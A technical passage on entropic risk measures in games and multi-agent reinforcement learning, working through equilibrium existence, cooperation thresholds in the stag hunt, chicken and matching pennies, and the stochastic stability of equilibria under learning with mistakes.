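For a risk-seeking agent, the dual form has a maximum in place of the minimum, which makes the aggregate value convex, and the proof fails. Matching pennies shows that the result fails too. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let m be the matcher's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, so that m is 1 or −1 for a pure action and 0 for a fair toss. If the opponent shows heads with probability y, the matcher's aggregate value is

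(1/β) log [y exp(βm) + (1 − y) exp(−βm)].

If the opponent tosses a fair coin, a matcher with β = 1 values tossing its own coin at 0 and always showing heads, or always showing tails, at 0.434. At β = −1, tossing is still worth 0 but always showing the same side is worth −0.434, so a risk-averse matcher strictly prefers to toss.

For positive β, the value is strictly convex in m whenever the opponent mixes, so only a pure action can be a best response. The matcher's best response is also pure when the opponent does not mix, so the matcher plays a pure action in any equilibrium. But the opponent's only best response to a pure action is to show the other side, and the matcher would then want to switch, so no equilibrium exists. One risk-seeking player of this kind is enough to rule out an equilibrium, even if the other is risk-neutral. Games with pure equilibria are safer. In the stag hunt,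 for example, both hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria.

The example also shows that the aggregate version can, oddly, assign different values to mixes with the same distribution of returns. Against a fair toss, the matcher wins or loses 1 with equal probability whatever it does, yet at β = 1 the value ranges from 0 to 0.434 depending on the mix.

Azrieli and Teper (2009), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium Existence in Games with Incomplete Information*, found the same asymmetry in games where payoffs also depend on an unknown state of nature. Given continuous and monotone preferences, equilibrium exists in every such game if and only if all players are averse to uncertainty.

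### Risk measures that make players refuse to mix

Mazumdar and colleagues write that an agent's own randomness must be excluded because an equilibrium may otherwise not exist. This is true for some risk measures, but not for entropic risk.

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, gives a two-player game in which Row wins a from Column if both choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid matching, so there is no pure equilibrium. Crawford supposes that at least one player has strictly quasiconvex preferences, meaning that a random choice between two different gambles is always worse than the better of them. If the player likes both gambles equally, randomising is worse than either. With such a player, the game has no Nash equilibrium when a and b differ.

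Fiat and Papadimitriou analyse the same game with a risk-neutral Column and a Row who maximises expected winnings minus their variance. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 2. If Column plays its second action with probability 0.577, each of Row's actions is worth 0.179, but a coin toss between them is worth only 0.045. The first action wins 0.42 on average and the second 1.15, so choosing between them at random adds variance. As Column's probability rises past 0.577, Row switches from always playing its first action to always playing its second. Column will mix only if Row plays its first action two thirds of the time, so the game has no equilibrium.

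Players who maximise entropic risk over all sources of randomness do have an equilibrium in this game. With β = −1 for both, Row plays its first action 79 per cent of the time and Column plays its second action 42 per cent of the time, compared with 67 and 33 per cent when both are risk-neutral.

Games often have no equilibrium when the players dislike variance. Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that if a player's valuation is strictly convex in its own probabilities, then in almost every game that player uses a pure strategy in any equilibrium. Only about 63 per cent of large random games have a pure equilibrium, so if every player has such a valuation, about 37 per cent have no equilibrium. The exceptions include Crawford's game with a = b, where a fair toss by Column gives Row the same distribution of winnings whatever Row does, so Row has no reason to avoid mixing.

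Their theorem about "risk-averse" players doesn't cover agents that use entropic risk over everything, even when β is negative. It requires strict convexity, which Fiat and Papadimitriou define as a mixture being worth less than the average for every pair of distinct payoff distributions. Entropic risk with a negative β is convex in the agent's own mix, as in the previous section, where a coin toss between going and staying was worth slightly less than the average of the two options. But it isn't strictly convex, because a mixture of two options that the agent values equally is worth the same as either one, and this is the case that matters for equilibrium.

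Crawford traces the difference to the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, a person who prefers gamble A to gamble B also prefers a mix of A and a third gamble to the same mix with B in place of A. Mean minus variance violates the axiom, while entropic risk satisfies it because it ranks gambles by their expected exponential utility, and taking a logarithm afterwards changes the values without changing their order.

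Crawford's own remedy is to change the equilibrium concept instead of the preferences. In an "equilibrium in beliefs", the probabilities describe what each player expects the other to do, so neither player has to randomize. Every action that a player thinks the other might take must be a best response for the other. Such an equilibrium exists whenever preferences are continuous, so it would also exist in matching pennies with aggregate risk-seeking players. Each player would think the other equally likely to play heads or tails, and each would play one of them for certain. The remedy suits a single play better than a learning process, because an agent that sees its opponent play heads every time will soon stop believing that heads and tails are equally likely.

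### The partner's policy under attack

Risk aversion over the others' actions has a second reading, as robustness to being wrong about them. For negative β, the aggregate value equals the minimum over distributions p of

Σ_c p(c) Σ_b x(b) r(b, c) + (1/|β|) KL(p‖y).

The agent plans as if an adversary could replace the partner's policy y with a worse one, p, while incurring a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between them. Under the aggregate version, the adversary knows the agent's mixed strategy but must choose a single p for all the actions the agent might draw. Under the action-dependent version, the adversary can choose a different p for each action.

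This is why hedging helps only in the aggregate version. Suppose the partner in the stag hunt chooses by tossing a coin and β is −1. Against a hunter who always goes for the stag, the adversary cuts the partner's chance of joining in from 50 to 1.8 per cent. Against a hunter who also tosses a coin, it cuts the chance only to 11.9 per cent. The partner's choice now changes the hunter's average reward by 2 instead of 4, so the adversary gains less relative to the penalty for changing that chance.

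Hedging can even make both sides of a zero-sum game better off by their own valuations. Mazumdar and colleagues use a game in which Row wins 1 from Column if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Row has β = −10, Column has β = −1, and Column plays the first action 30 per cent of the time. If Row raises its own probability of the first action from 10 to 30 per cent, its expected winnings fall from 0.66 to 0.58, but its aggregate value rises from 0.220 to 0.416 because its winnings now depend less on Column's action. Column's value also rises, from −0.666 to −0.596.

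With three or more agents, the adversary controls the joint action of all the other agents. Mazumdar and colleagues describe this as merging the opponents into one, who is penalized for deviating from the product of their separate policies. The agent therefore guards against some collusion that partners acting independently could not achieve.

This robustness is limited because the KL penalty is infinite for any action the partner never takes, so the adversary can only change the probabilities of actions the partner already sometimes takes. Hunting stag is worth 3.571 at β = −1 and 0.921 at β = −5 if the partner hunts stag 99 per cent of the time, but 4 at every β if the partner always does. Risk aversion therefore doesn't protect an agent that has wrongly concluded that its partner never defects.

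For risk-seeking agents, the adversary becomes a helper. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent values a state as if all agents could shift to a better joint policy, subject to a KL penalty. This imagined policy may correlate the agents' actions, even though the real agents choose independently. The paper allows this correlation because optimising over independent shifts is generally intractable.

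### Separate attitudes to teammates and to chance

Teammates may learn to cooperate, but an agent's optimism doesn't change the odds of random events in the environment. *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces DRIMA, a learning system for teams with a shared reward that has separate settings for risk from teammates' actions and risk from random transitions and rewards. A designer can therefore make the agents optimistic about each other while keeping them closer to neutral about the environment.

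DRIMA learns the quantiles of the return distribution instead of using entropic risk. A quantile is the level that the return falls below with a given probability. DRIMA's two risk levels are inputs to the networks that estimate these quantiles, so they can't be converted directly into values of β. One network estimates the value of joint actions and takes the environmental risk level. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the agents' own networks take the teammate risk level. These networks learn with the joint network as a guide.

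Son, Kim and colleagues tested DRIMA on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit is an agent with a partial view. Their talk, *DRIMA*, lists four kinds of test: ordinary battles, battles with heavy exploration during training, battles with rewards that can lead agents to a poor local optimum, and battles in which some units act randomly or adversarially at test time. DRIMA did significantly better than earlier methods across these scenarios, including some where those methods learned only a very poor policy. The results support separating the two risks in teams, but the tests did not include agents with conflicting rewards.

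DRIMA's agents act separately after training, so their individual choices should together form the joint action that is best for the team under the chosen risk measure. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) prove in *RiskQ* that DRIMA does not guarantee this for conditional value at risk. This is hard to guarantee because most risk measures do not add up across agents; the median of a sum, for example, is generally not the sum of the medians. Entropic risk does add up when the parts are independent, but teammates' contributions to a shared reward usually depend on each other.

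The same separation is easy to write down with entropic risk, using a coefficient β_a for actions and another, β_e, for the environment:

V(s) = (1/β_a) log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(β_a Q(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β_e) log Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) exp(β_e V(s′)).

With no discounting, equal coefficients give Fei and Xu's objective, and letting β_e go to 0 gives the joint-action objective. An agent with β_a = 1 and β_e = −1 is optimistic about its partner and cautious about chance, and it values "go" in the worked example at 2.309. When the coefficients differ, however, the value is no longer the entropic risk of the total return, and a single exponential recursion no longer covers both steps.

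Tao and Xu (2026) divide uncertainty about other players further in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*. Their players know neither their rivals' private characteristics, such as production costs, nor the distribution these come from. Each player applies one risk measure to the rivals' characteristics and another to its ignorance of the distribution. Entropic risk is one of the measures Tao and Xu consider. They prove that an equilibrium exists under suitable conditions, and that it is unique if each player's own action affects its incentives more than the rivals' actions combined. Observing more rounds removes the ignorance about the distribution, but the risk from the rivals' current characteristics remains.

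## Calculations for two-player, two-action games

In a game played once with known payoffs, an agent's only risk comes from the other player's action. With two players and two actions each, a short calculation gives the effect of β exactly. The numbers in this section are worked examples computed from the payoffs, not observations of play.

### Transforming the payoffs

The best replies are those of ordinary expected-payoff maximisers in a game where each player's payoff u is replaced by exp(βu), or by −exp(βu) if that player's β is negative. This rule works for Fei and Xu's objective and for the action-dependent version, but not for the aggregate version.

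Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, use the equivalent form (exp(βu) − 1)/β, which covers both signs and approaches u as β goes to 0. The prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken below all have payoffs between 0 and 4, which become:

| Payoff | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | 1.718 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 2 | 6.389 |
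| 3 | 0.950 | 3 | 19.086 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4 | 53.598 |

Changing β preserves the order of the payoffs but changes the gaps between them. At β = 1, the step from 3 to 4 is about 20 times as large as the step from 0 to 1, and at β = −1 it is about a twentieth as large. Because the order is preserved, the best reply to a known action of the partner is the same at every β. So are the pure equilibria and any dominant actions, which are best whatever the partner does. β can still change how likely a partner's action must be before an agent switches from one action to the other, and this can change the mixed equilibria.

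Other increasing functions, such as the square root, also preserve the order. Sandomirskiy and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming that players may treat unrelated games separately, which they call narrow bracketing. They prove that if players also favour actions with a higher average of some increasing function of money, and all use the same rule, the function must be exponential or linear. In the stag hunt below, a player with square-root utility hunts stag if its partner does so with probability of at least 0.747. If the player also receives a sure 100 from an unrelated game, the threshold drops to 0.602. For an agent that maximises entropic risk, the extra 100 does not change the threshold.

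### The prisoner's dilemma

In this one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Adding 1 to a random payoff adds 1 to its entropic risk, so the entropic risk of defecting is 1 higher than that of cooperating at every β, whatever the player believes about its partner. With other prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the advantage of defecting may vary with β but remains positive, so cooperation is never a best reply, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

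Dominance is less robust in games with three or more actions, because a mixture of two actions can dominate a third. Suppose a player can bet on "left" or "right", which pays 4 if the opponent goes that way and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 1. Tossing a coin to choose the bet yields 2 on average whatever the opponent does, so a risk-neutral player never takes the sure 1. At β = −1 the coin toss is worth only 0.675, and the sure 1 becomes the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to go left or right.

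*The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) proves that risk aversion always enlarges the set of rationalizable actions and that risk-seeking shrinks it. An action is rationalizable if a player can justify it by some belief about opponents who also play rationally. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) examines which changes to payoffs preserve dominance in every finite problem. The direction of the change always matters, but its curvature matters only when mixtures of actions can dominate. With two actions, a mixture can dominate one of them only if the other already does, so changes in risk attitude do not affect dominance in the prisoner's dilemma.

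### The stag hunt and the cooperation threshold

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) uses a stag hunt that differs from the earlier one in one payoff. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 if the partner does too, and 2 otherwise. Hunting stag still gives 4 with a partner and 0 alone.

Write a = 4 and b = 0 for the payoffs of hunting stag when the partner hunts stag or hare, and c = 2 and d = 3 for the corresponding payoffs of hunting hare. Let x be the probability that the partner hunts stag. For positive β, stag is at least as good as hare if

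x exp(βa) + (1 − x) exp(βb) ≥ x exp(βc) + (1 − x) exp(βd).

Collecting the terms in x and in 1 − x gives

x [exp(βa) − exp(βc)] ≥ (1 − x) [exp(βd) − exp(βb)].

The left bracket is the transformed gain from having chosen stag if the partner turns up, and the right bracket is the transformed loss if the partner doesn't. The two sides are equal at the cooperation threshold,

x* = [exp(βd) − exp(βb)] / ([exp(βa) − exp(βc)] + [exp(βd) − exp(βb)]).

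For negative β, the inequality reverses and both brackets change sign, so the formula is unchanged. At β = 0 it becomes (d − b)/((a − c) + (d − b)), which is 3/5 here.

| | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of stag if the partner tosses a coin | 0.675 | 2 | 3.325 |
| Value of hare if the partner tosses a coin | 2.380 | 2.5 | 2.620 |
| Cooperation threshold | 0.890 | 0.6 | 0.288 |

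A risk-averse hunter needs to believe there is at least an 89 per cent chance that its partner will hunt stag before doing so itself, while a risk-seeking hunter needs only 29 per cent. The value of hare barely changes with β because its payoffs, 2 and 3, are close together, so almost all of the difference between these thresholds comes from stag, whose payoffs are 4 and 0.

Pease and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Playing It Safe*, call one action safer than another if making a player more risk-averse can only add to the beliefs at which the player prefers it. When there are two actions, neither dominant, and the opponent has two possible moves, the safer action is the one whose payoffs lie within the range of the other's. Hare is therefore safer than Stag, since its payoffs of 2 and 3 lie between Stag's 0 and 4. This result holds for every increasing, concave transformation of utility, so the direction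 of the effect does not depend on the exponential form.

Risk attitudes can also change which equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning the one whose action is the better reply to a partner who plays each action with probability one half. In the stag hunt above, the risk-dominant action is hare for a risk-neutral player and stag once β exceeds about 0.281, where the threshold passes one half. In Pease and Whitmeyer's example, one action gives a payoff of 16 or 0 and the other gives 7 or 8. The first has the higher average, 8 against 7.5, but a player with square-root utility prefers the second. An agent that maximises entropic risk switches to the second when β falls below about −0.016, and such a small coefficient matters only because 16 and 0 are so far apart.

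Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the maximin equilibrium, as it does here, every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 occurs at some β. As β rises, the threshold for the payoff-dominant action falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The range is narrower when the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin. For example, if stag yields 4 against a partner who plays stag and 1 against one who plays hare, while hare yields 0 and 2, the threshold for stag is 0.192, 0.2 and 0.080 at β = −1, 0 and 1. It never rises above 0.217, so the hunter prefers stag at every β if its partner chooses by tossing a fair coin.

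For a risk-neutral player, only the difference between its two actions' payoffs matters, given each action the partner might take. At other values of β, the payoff levels matter too. Suppose the hunter receives an extra 3 whenever its partner hunts hare, regardless of its own action. Stag now yields 4 if the partner hunts stag and 3 if it hunts hare, while hare yields 2 and 6. The risk-neutral threshold is still 0.6, but the other two thresholds swap, to 0.288 at β = −1 and 0.890 at β = 1, because hare is now the riskier action. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that, under narrow bracketing and two mild conditions, players who never respond to such additions must act as if they were risk-neutral. Adding a bonus that an agent cannot influence may therefore change how a risk-sensitive agent plays.

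### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both dare, each gets 0. These are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs with 0 and 1 swapped, so the best reply to a daring opponent is now to swerve. The two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other dares, exist at every β. There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability p.

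To keep a driver indifferent, p must balance the gain from daring when the opponent swerves against the gain from swerving when the opponent dares:

p [exp(4β) − exp(3β)] = (1 − p) [exp(β) − 1].

The left bracket is exp(3β) times the right one, so

p = 1/(1 + exp(3β)).

The gains from 3 to 4 and from 0 to 1 are both 1 in units of reward, and risk-neutral drivers swerve half the time. At β = 1, however, the first gain counts 20 times as much as the second. The opponent must then swerve only a twentieth as often as it dares, or the driver would always dare.

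| | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a driver swerves | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Both dare | 0.2% | 25% | 91% |
| Average payoff | 2.95 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Entropic risk of the payoff, at the driver's own β | 2.74 | 2 | 1.26 |

The risk-seeking drivers do worse even by their own valuation. They value the game at 1.26, which is above their expected payoff of 0.23 but below the 3 they would get if both swerved.

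In both games, a positive β makes players risk-seeking and favours the action that pays either 4 or 0. In the stag hunt, this action helps the partner, who cannot catch a stag alone, so risk-seeking helps players reach the better outcome. In chicken, the action hurts the opponent, and both drivers get 0 if both choose it, so risk-seeking leads players to the worst outcome.

This comparison uses the stag hunt's threshold and chicken's mixed equilibrium, and the difference is deliberate. The stag hunt has a symmetric mixed equilibrium as well, in which each hunter hunts stag with the threshold probability. Read naively, it would imply that hunters with β = 1 go after the stag less often than risk-neutral ones, 29 per cent of the time instead of 60. But that equilibrium is a tipping point. If the partner is slightly more likely than 0.288 to hunt stag, the best reply is always to hunt stag,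 which takes play further from the mixture. In chicken, an opponent who swerves slightly too often makes daring the best reply, which pushes play back. (Drivers who can tell their roles apart may still settle on one swerving and the other daring.)

A mediator can prevent the crash, but β limits how often it can have both drivers swerve. Suppose it recommends that both swerve with probability w, and otherwise picks one driver at random to dare while the other swerves. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and obeys. A driver told to swerve doesn't know what the other will do, and obeys only if the other's chance of swerving is at most p. The scheme is therefore a correlated equilibrium if w is at most p/(2 − p), which is 0.909, 0.333 and 0.024 at β = −1, 0 and 1. With w at these limits, the average payoffs are 2.95, 2.67 and 2.51. The mediator raises the average payoff from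 0.23 to 2.51 for risk-seeking drivers (β = 1), but adds almost nothing for risk-averse drivers (β = −1).

### Matching pennies, and how β moves the opponent

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between actions, so a change in one player's β changes the opponent's equilibrium probabilities. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) discusses a game that isolates this effect. The row player chooses up or down, and the column player chooses left or right. Row earns 9 at (up, left), 1 at (down, right), and 0 otherwise. Column earns 1 when row earns 0, and 0 otherwise.

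Let p be the probability that column plays left, the side on which row can win 9. Row is indifferent if p [exp(9β) − 1] = (1 − p) [exp(β) − 1], where β is row's coefficient, so

p = [exp(β) − 1] / ([exp(9β) − 1] + [exp(β) − 1]).

| | Row's β = −0.5 | Row's β = 0 | Row's β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column plays left | 0.285 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Row plays up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Row's average winnings | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

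The more the row player likes risk, the more it values the possible payoff of 9, and the less often the column player must give it the chance to win that payoff. The column player plays against the risk-averse row player as it would against a risk-neutral one whose payoff was about 2.5 instead of 9, and against the risk-seeking row player as if that payoff were about 137.

Row plays up half the time in every case, because this keeps column indifferent between its two actions. Column's β has no effect either, because column's payoffs are always 0 or 1, and transforming two numbers only shifts and stretches the scale. People do not mix this way in the laboratory, and their departures from it are used as evidence in the later section on experiments.

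Row's average winnings are highest when it is risk-averse. Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, explain when this happens. As a player becomes more risk-averse, its riskier action loses appeal, and the opponent has to sweeten that action to restore indifference. If the player always wants the opponent to make the same choice, as each driver in chicken wants the other to swerve, the sweetening can only help. In other games it raises the player's expected payoff when the opponent's choice matters enough to the player, relative to the opponent's own incentives. The table gives one player's average payoff in the mixed equilibrium as only that player's β changes and the opponent stays risk-neutral:

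| Game | Risk-averse (β = −1) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3.36 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Stag hunt | 2.98 | 2.40 | 1.78 |

For payoffs drawn independently from the same distribution, Engelmann and Steiner calculate that risk aversion raises the player's expected payoff in more than three quarters of the games with a mixed equilibrium, though in some of these only when β is near 0. Risk aversion can also lower the expected payoff. Suppose that in matching pennies a risk-neutral column player earns 20 instead of 1 when row plays up and column plays right. To keep column indifferent, row must now play up only once in 21 times, so it rarely collects the 9 that column's concession makes more likely. Row's average winnings are then 0.80 when it is risk-averse (β = −0.5), 0.90 when it is risk-neutral (β = 0) and 0.95 when it is risk-seeking (β = 0.5). In every case,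 the effect depends on the opponent knowing or learning the player's actual risk attitude and responding to it.

Weinstein proves that at very large positive or negative β, all Nash equilibria of generic two-player games are close to pure. In chicken, the mixed equilibrium approaches both drivers daring for certain as β increases, even though that pair of actions is not an equilibrium. Matching pennies is an exception because of its tied payoffs, and the row player plays up half the time at any β.

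### Repetition, random transitions and learning

Repetition can make β matter even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after every round there is another with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, after which they defect for good. A player who cooperates throughout earns 3 per round. One who defects at once earns 4 and then 1 per round. Comparing the entropic risks of the two totals, without discounting, shows that cooperation is an equilibrium if

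δ ≥ 1/(exp(β) + exp(2β) + exp(3β)).

The chance of continuing, δ, that is required for cooperation is 0.27 at β = 0.1, 0.33 at β = 0 and 0.84 at β = −0.5. Below β ≈ −0.61, no δ less than 1 is enough. At β = −1 and δ = 0.99, the game lasts 100 rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns 300 on average and defecting earns 103, but the player prefers to defect because defecting has an entropic risk of 8.15, compared with 7.55 for cooperating. The risk-averse player gives so much weight to the game ending early that it takes the extra 1 immediately. If the players knew the number of rounds in advance, backward induction would lead them to defect throughout at every β.

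The rule that order is preserved can fail when transitions are random. In a Markov game, the entries in each state's payoff table are action values, which include the risk of what happens next and so depend on β. An action that leads to a gamble may dominate the alternatives at one β and be dominated at another, even if the partner's action is certain.

The calculations also treat the partner's probabilities as known and fixed, but a learner has to estimate them from play while its partner is learning too. The cooperation threshold gives the best reply to each estimate. In the stag hunt, a population of learners can settle on either of two pure equilibria, and the outcome also depends on how the learners revise their choices and how often they make mistakes.

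## Proofs about long-run behaviour in coordination games

Mohammadi and colleagues determine which of the stag hunt's two pure equilibria a population of learners favours by letting the learners make rare mistakes and working out where the population spends its time in the long run.

### Revisions, mistakes and stochastic stability

In the model, N agents meet at random to play a two-action game. The example here is the stag hunt in which stag pays 4 or 0 and hare pays 2 or 3. At each step, one randomly drawn agent may change its action. The agent treats the current share of stag hunters, x, as the probability that its partner will hunt stag, and compares the entropic risks of the two actions. All agents have the same β. Stag is the better reply if x is above the cooperation threshold x*, and hare if x is below it. Without mistakes, the population would reach a state where everyone hunts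 stag or everyone hunts hare, and stay there.

The agents' mistakes follow one of two standard models, each with a noise level η:

- In best response with mutations, the agent picks the worse action with probability exp(−1/η), however bad that action is.
- In logit choice, the odds of picking the worse action are exp(−Δ/η), where Δ is the difference between the two entropic risks. Expensive mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones.

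With either kind of noise, the population can get from any state to any other, so in the long run it spends a definite fraction of its time in each. A state is stochastically stable if its fraction stays above zero as η goes to 0, and uniquely stable if its fraction goes to 1.

With mutations, we can find the stable state by counting the mistakes needed to leave each state. Take 100 risk-neutral agents, for whom x* is 0.6. If everyone hunts hare, 60 agents must switch to stag by mistake before stag becomes as good a reply as hare, whereas if everyone hunts stag, 40 mistaken switches to hare are enough. Each extra mistake multiplies the probability of an escape by roughly exp(−1/η), so as η shrinks, escapes from hare become vanishingly rare compared with escapes from stag, and the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

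With logit choice, the sizes of the mistakes matter as well as their number. The first agent to leave all-hare gives up 3, since stag pays 0 where hare pays 3, while the first to leave all-stag gives up only 2. The cost of an escape is the sum of these losses along the way to the threshold. In a large population, this is N times the average loss in the last two columns, which count a zero for every agent beyond the threshold:

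| β | Mistakes to leave all-hare (N = 100) | Mistakes to leave all-stag (N = 100) | Logit cost per agent, leaving all-hare | Logit cost per agent, leaving all-stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90 | 11 | 1.570 | 0.078 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 0.35 | 48 | 53 | 0.627 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 29 | 72 | 0.266 | 0.758 |

The stable equilibrium is the one that is harder to leave. At β = 0.35, this is all-stag when the noise comes from mutations and all-hare when it comes from logit choice.

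### The critical β

With mutations, leaving all-hare takes about Nx* mistakes and leaving all-stag takes about N(1 − x*), so a large population settles on stag if x* is below one half and on hare if it is above. For risk-neutral agents, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that rare mutations select the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-action games with two equilibria of this kind. A nonzero β is equivalent to transforming the payoffs exponentially and then applying the risk-dominance criterion.

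Mohammadi and colleagues prove that symmetric two-action coordination games have a single critical β when the payoff-dominant and maximin equilibria differ. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is uniquely stable above this value, and the maximin equilibrium is uniquely stable below it. If the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, it is uniquely stable at every β. These results hold for either kind of noise, provided the population is sufficiently large.

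In the first case, the proof for mutations needs only that x* falls continuously from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as β rises, so it passes one half exactly once. In the stag hunt, write y for exp(β). The threshold equals one half when the transformed gain from stag equals the transformed loss:

y⁴ − y² = y³ − 1.

Dividing by y − 1 removes the spurious solution at β = 0 and leaves y³ = y + 1. The solution is y ≈ 1.325, so stag becomes risk-dominant at the critical value β ≈ 0.281.

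For logit choice, the two escape costs are equal when the advantage of stag over hare, averaged over all values of x from 0 to 1, is zero. If an action pays either p or a larger amount q, its average entropic risk over those values is

(q exp(βq) − p exp(βp)) / (exp(βq) − exp(βp)) − 1/β.

Setting this equal for stag (0 and 4) and hare (2 and 3) gives

4y⁴/(y⁴ − 1) = (3y − 2)/(y − 1),

which reduces to y³ = y + 2. Now y ≈ 1.521 and the critical β is about 0.420. It is higher than with mutations because the mistakes that lead away from all-hare are individually more expensive. Both values are positive, so a risk-neutral population settles on the safe equilibrium in either case, and the agents must be distinctly risk-seeking before they settle on stag.

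The second case covers games such as the earlier variant in which stag yields 4 or 1 and hare yields 0 or 2. The threshold for stag in that game never exceeds 0.217, so a population of 100 needs at most 22 mistakes to move from all-hare to all-stag and at least 79 to move back.

Part of this was known for a wider class of preferences. In *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2019) studied agents who maximise the average of some increasing function u of their payoff and make mistakes at a uniform rate. Agents are risk-averse if u is concave and risk-seeking if it is convex. They prove that a risk-dominant action remains risk-dominant under every concave u if and only if it is also maximin, and under every convex u if and only if it is also payoff-dominant. Hare is risk-dominant and maximin, so it is selected at every negative β. It isn't payoff-dominant, so it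 is not risk-dominant under some convex u. Their result doesn't identify which u, but the critical β does for entropic risk.

Nax and Newton also let u change with the state of the population, as might happen if agents compared their payoffs with others'. With uniform mistakes, this makes no difference as long as the same action is risk-dominant in every state. An agent's β could therefore vary with the share of stag hunters, and a large population would still settle on hare if β always stayed below 0.281.

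### Two populations with different coefficients

Mohammadi and colleagues extend the model to two populations, where members of each play only against members of the other. Each population has its own payoffs and its own coefficient, β₁ or β₂. If an equilibrium has both properties for both populations, it is still uniquely stable for every pair of coefficients and either kind of noise, once both populations are large enough.

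When no equilibrium has both properties, the answer depends on the coefficients. With mutations, leaving an equilibrium requires mistakes in only one of the populations. If enough members of population 1 switch by mistake, the best reply of population 2 changes, and once population 2 switches to it, the best reply of population 1 changes too. The number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium is therefore the smaller of two counts, one for each population.

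Their example resembles the battle of the sexes, in which both sides want to coordinate but disagree about where:

| Own action, partner's action | Payoff in population 1 | Payoff in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 6 |

Population 1 prefers to meet at action 1 and population 2 at action 2, and each population's preferred action is also its riskier one. Let t₁ be the share of population 2 that must play action 1 before population 1 wants to play it too, and let t₂ be the share of population 1 that must play action 1 before population 2 wants to. When the populations are large and equal in size, comparing the escape costs shows that everyone ends up at action 1 if t₁ + t₂ is below 1 and at action 2 if it is above 1.

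The payoffs give t₁ = 1/(1 + exp(3β₁)). If β₂ is −0.5, 0 or 1, then t₂ is 0.140, 0.333 or 0.705, and population 1 gets its preferred equilibrium once β₁ exceeds about −0.60, −0.23 or 0.29, respectively. The more risk-seeking population 2 is, the more risk-seeking population 1 has to be to get that equilibrium. Risk-seeking works like bargaining power here, whereas in the stag hunt it benefits everyone.

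A simulation with 100 agents on each side accompanies the theorem. It covers three values of β₂ (−0.5, 0 and 1) and 30 values of β₁ between −2 and 2, with 250 runs for each pair of values. Each run starts with both populations split evenly between the actions and lasts 1,500 revisions. Mohammadi and colleagues count a run as coordinated if at least 95 per cent of each population ends at the same action. As β₁ rises, more runs end at action 1, and the switch happens near the value of β₁ at which the two escape costs are equal.

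This agreement is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. The noise level is η = 0.1, so the probability of a mistake is exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000. About 93 per cent of the runs should contain no mistakes, and none is likely to contain the dozens needed to leave an equilibrium. The runs therefore show where best replies lead from an even split. When the two populations start out moving in opposite directions, the outcome depends on which of them first pushes the other past its threshold. In large populations, this again depends on whether t₁ + t₂ is below 1, so the switch would appear in the same place without any noise. From other starting points, best replies can lead away from the stochastically stable action. For example, if both sides are risk-neutral and only a fifth of each population starts at action 1, best replies lead to action 2, even though action 1 is stochastically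 stable.

The general case of two populations with logit choice remains open. The probability of a mistake in one population depends on the current shares in the other, so the order in which the two populations make mistakes affects the probability of escaping an equilibrium, and the most likely escape is a path through a two-dimensional space. Mohammadi and colleagues have a proof only for equilibria that are both payoff-dominant and maximin.

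### More than two actions

For a single population with k actions and mutations, the theorem covers only coefficients β far enough from zero. Suppose that each player's payoff when everyone plays action i exceeds the highest possible payoff from any other action by a margin δ > 0. Then the state in which everyone plays i is uniquely stable if β is above (log 2)/δ and the population is large enough. In a coordination game, a payoff-dominant equilibrium always has such a margin.

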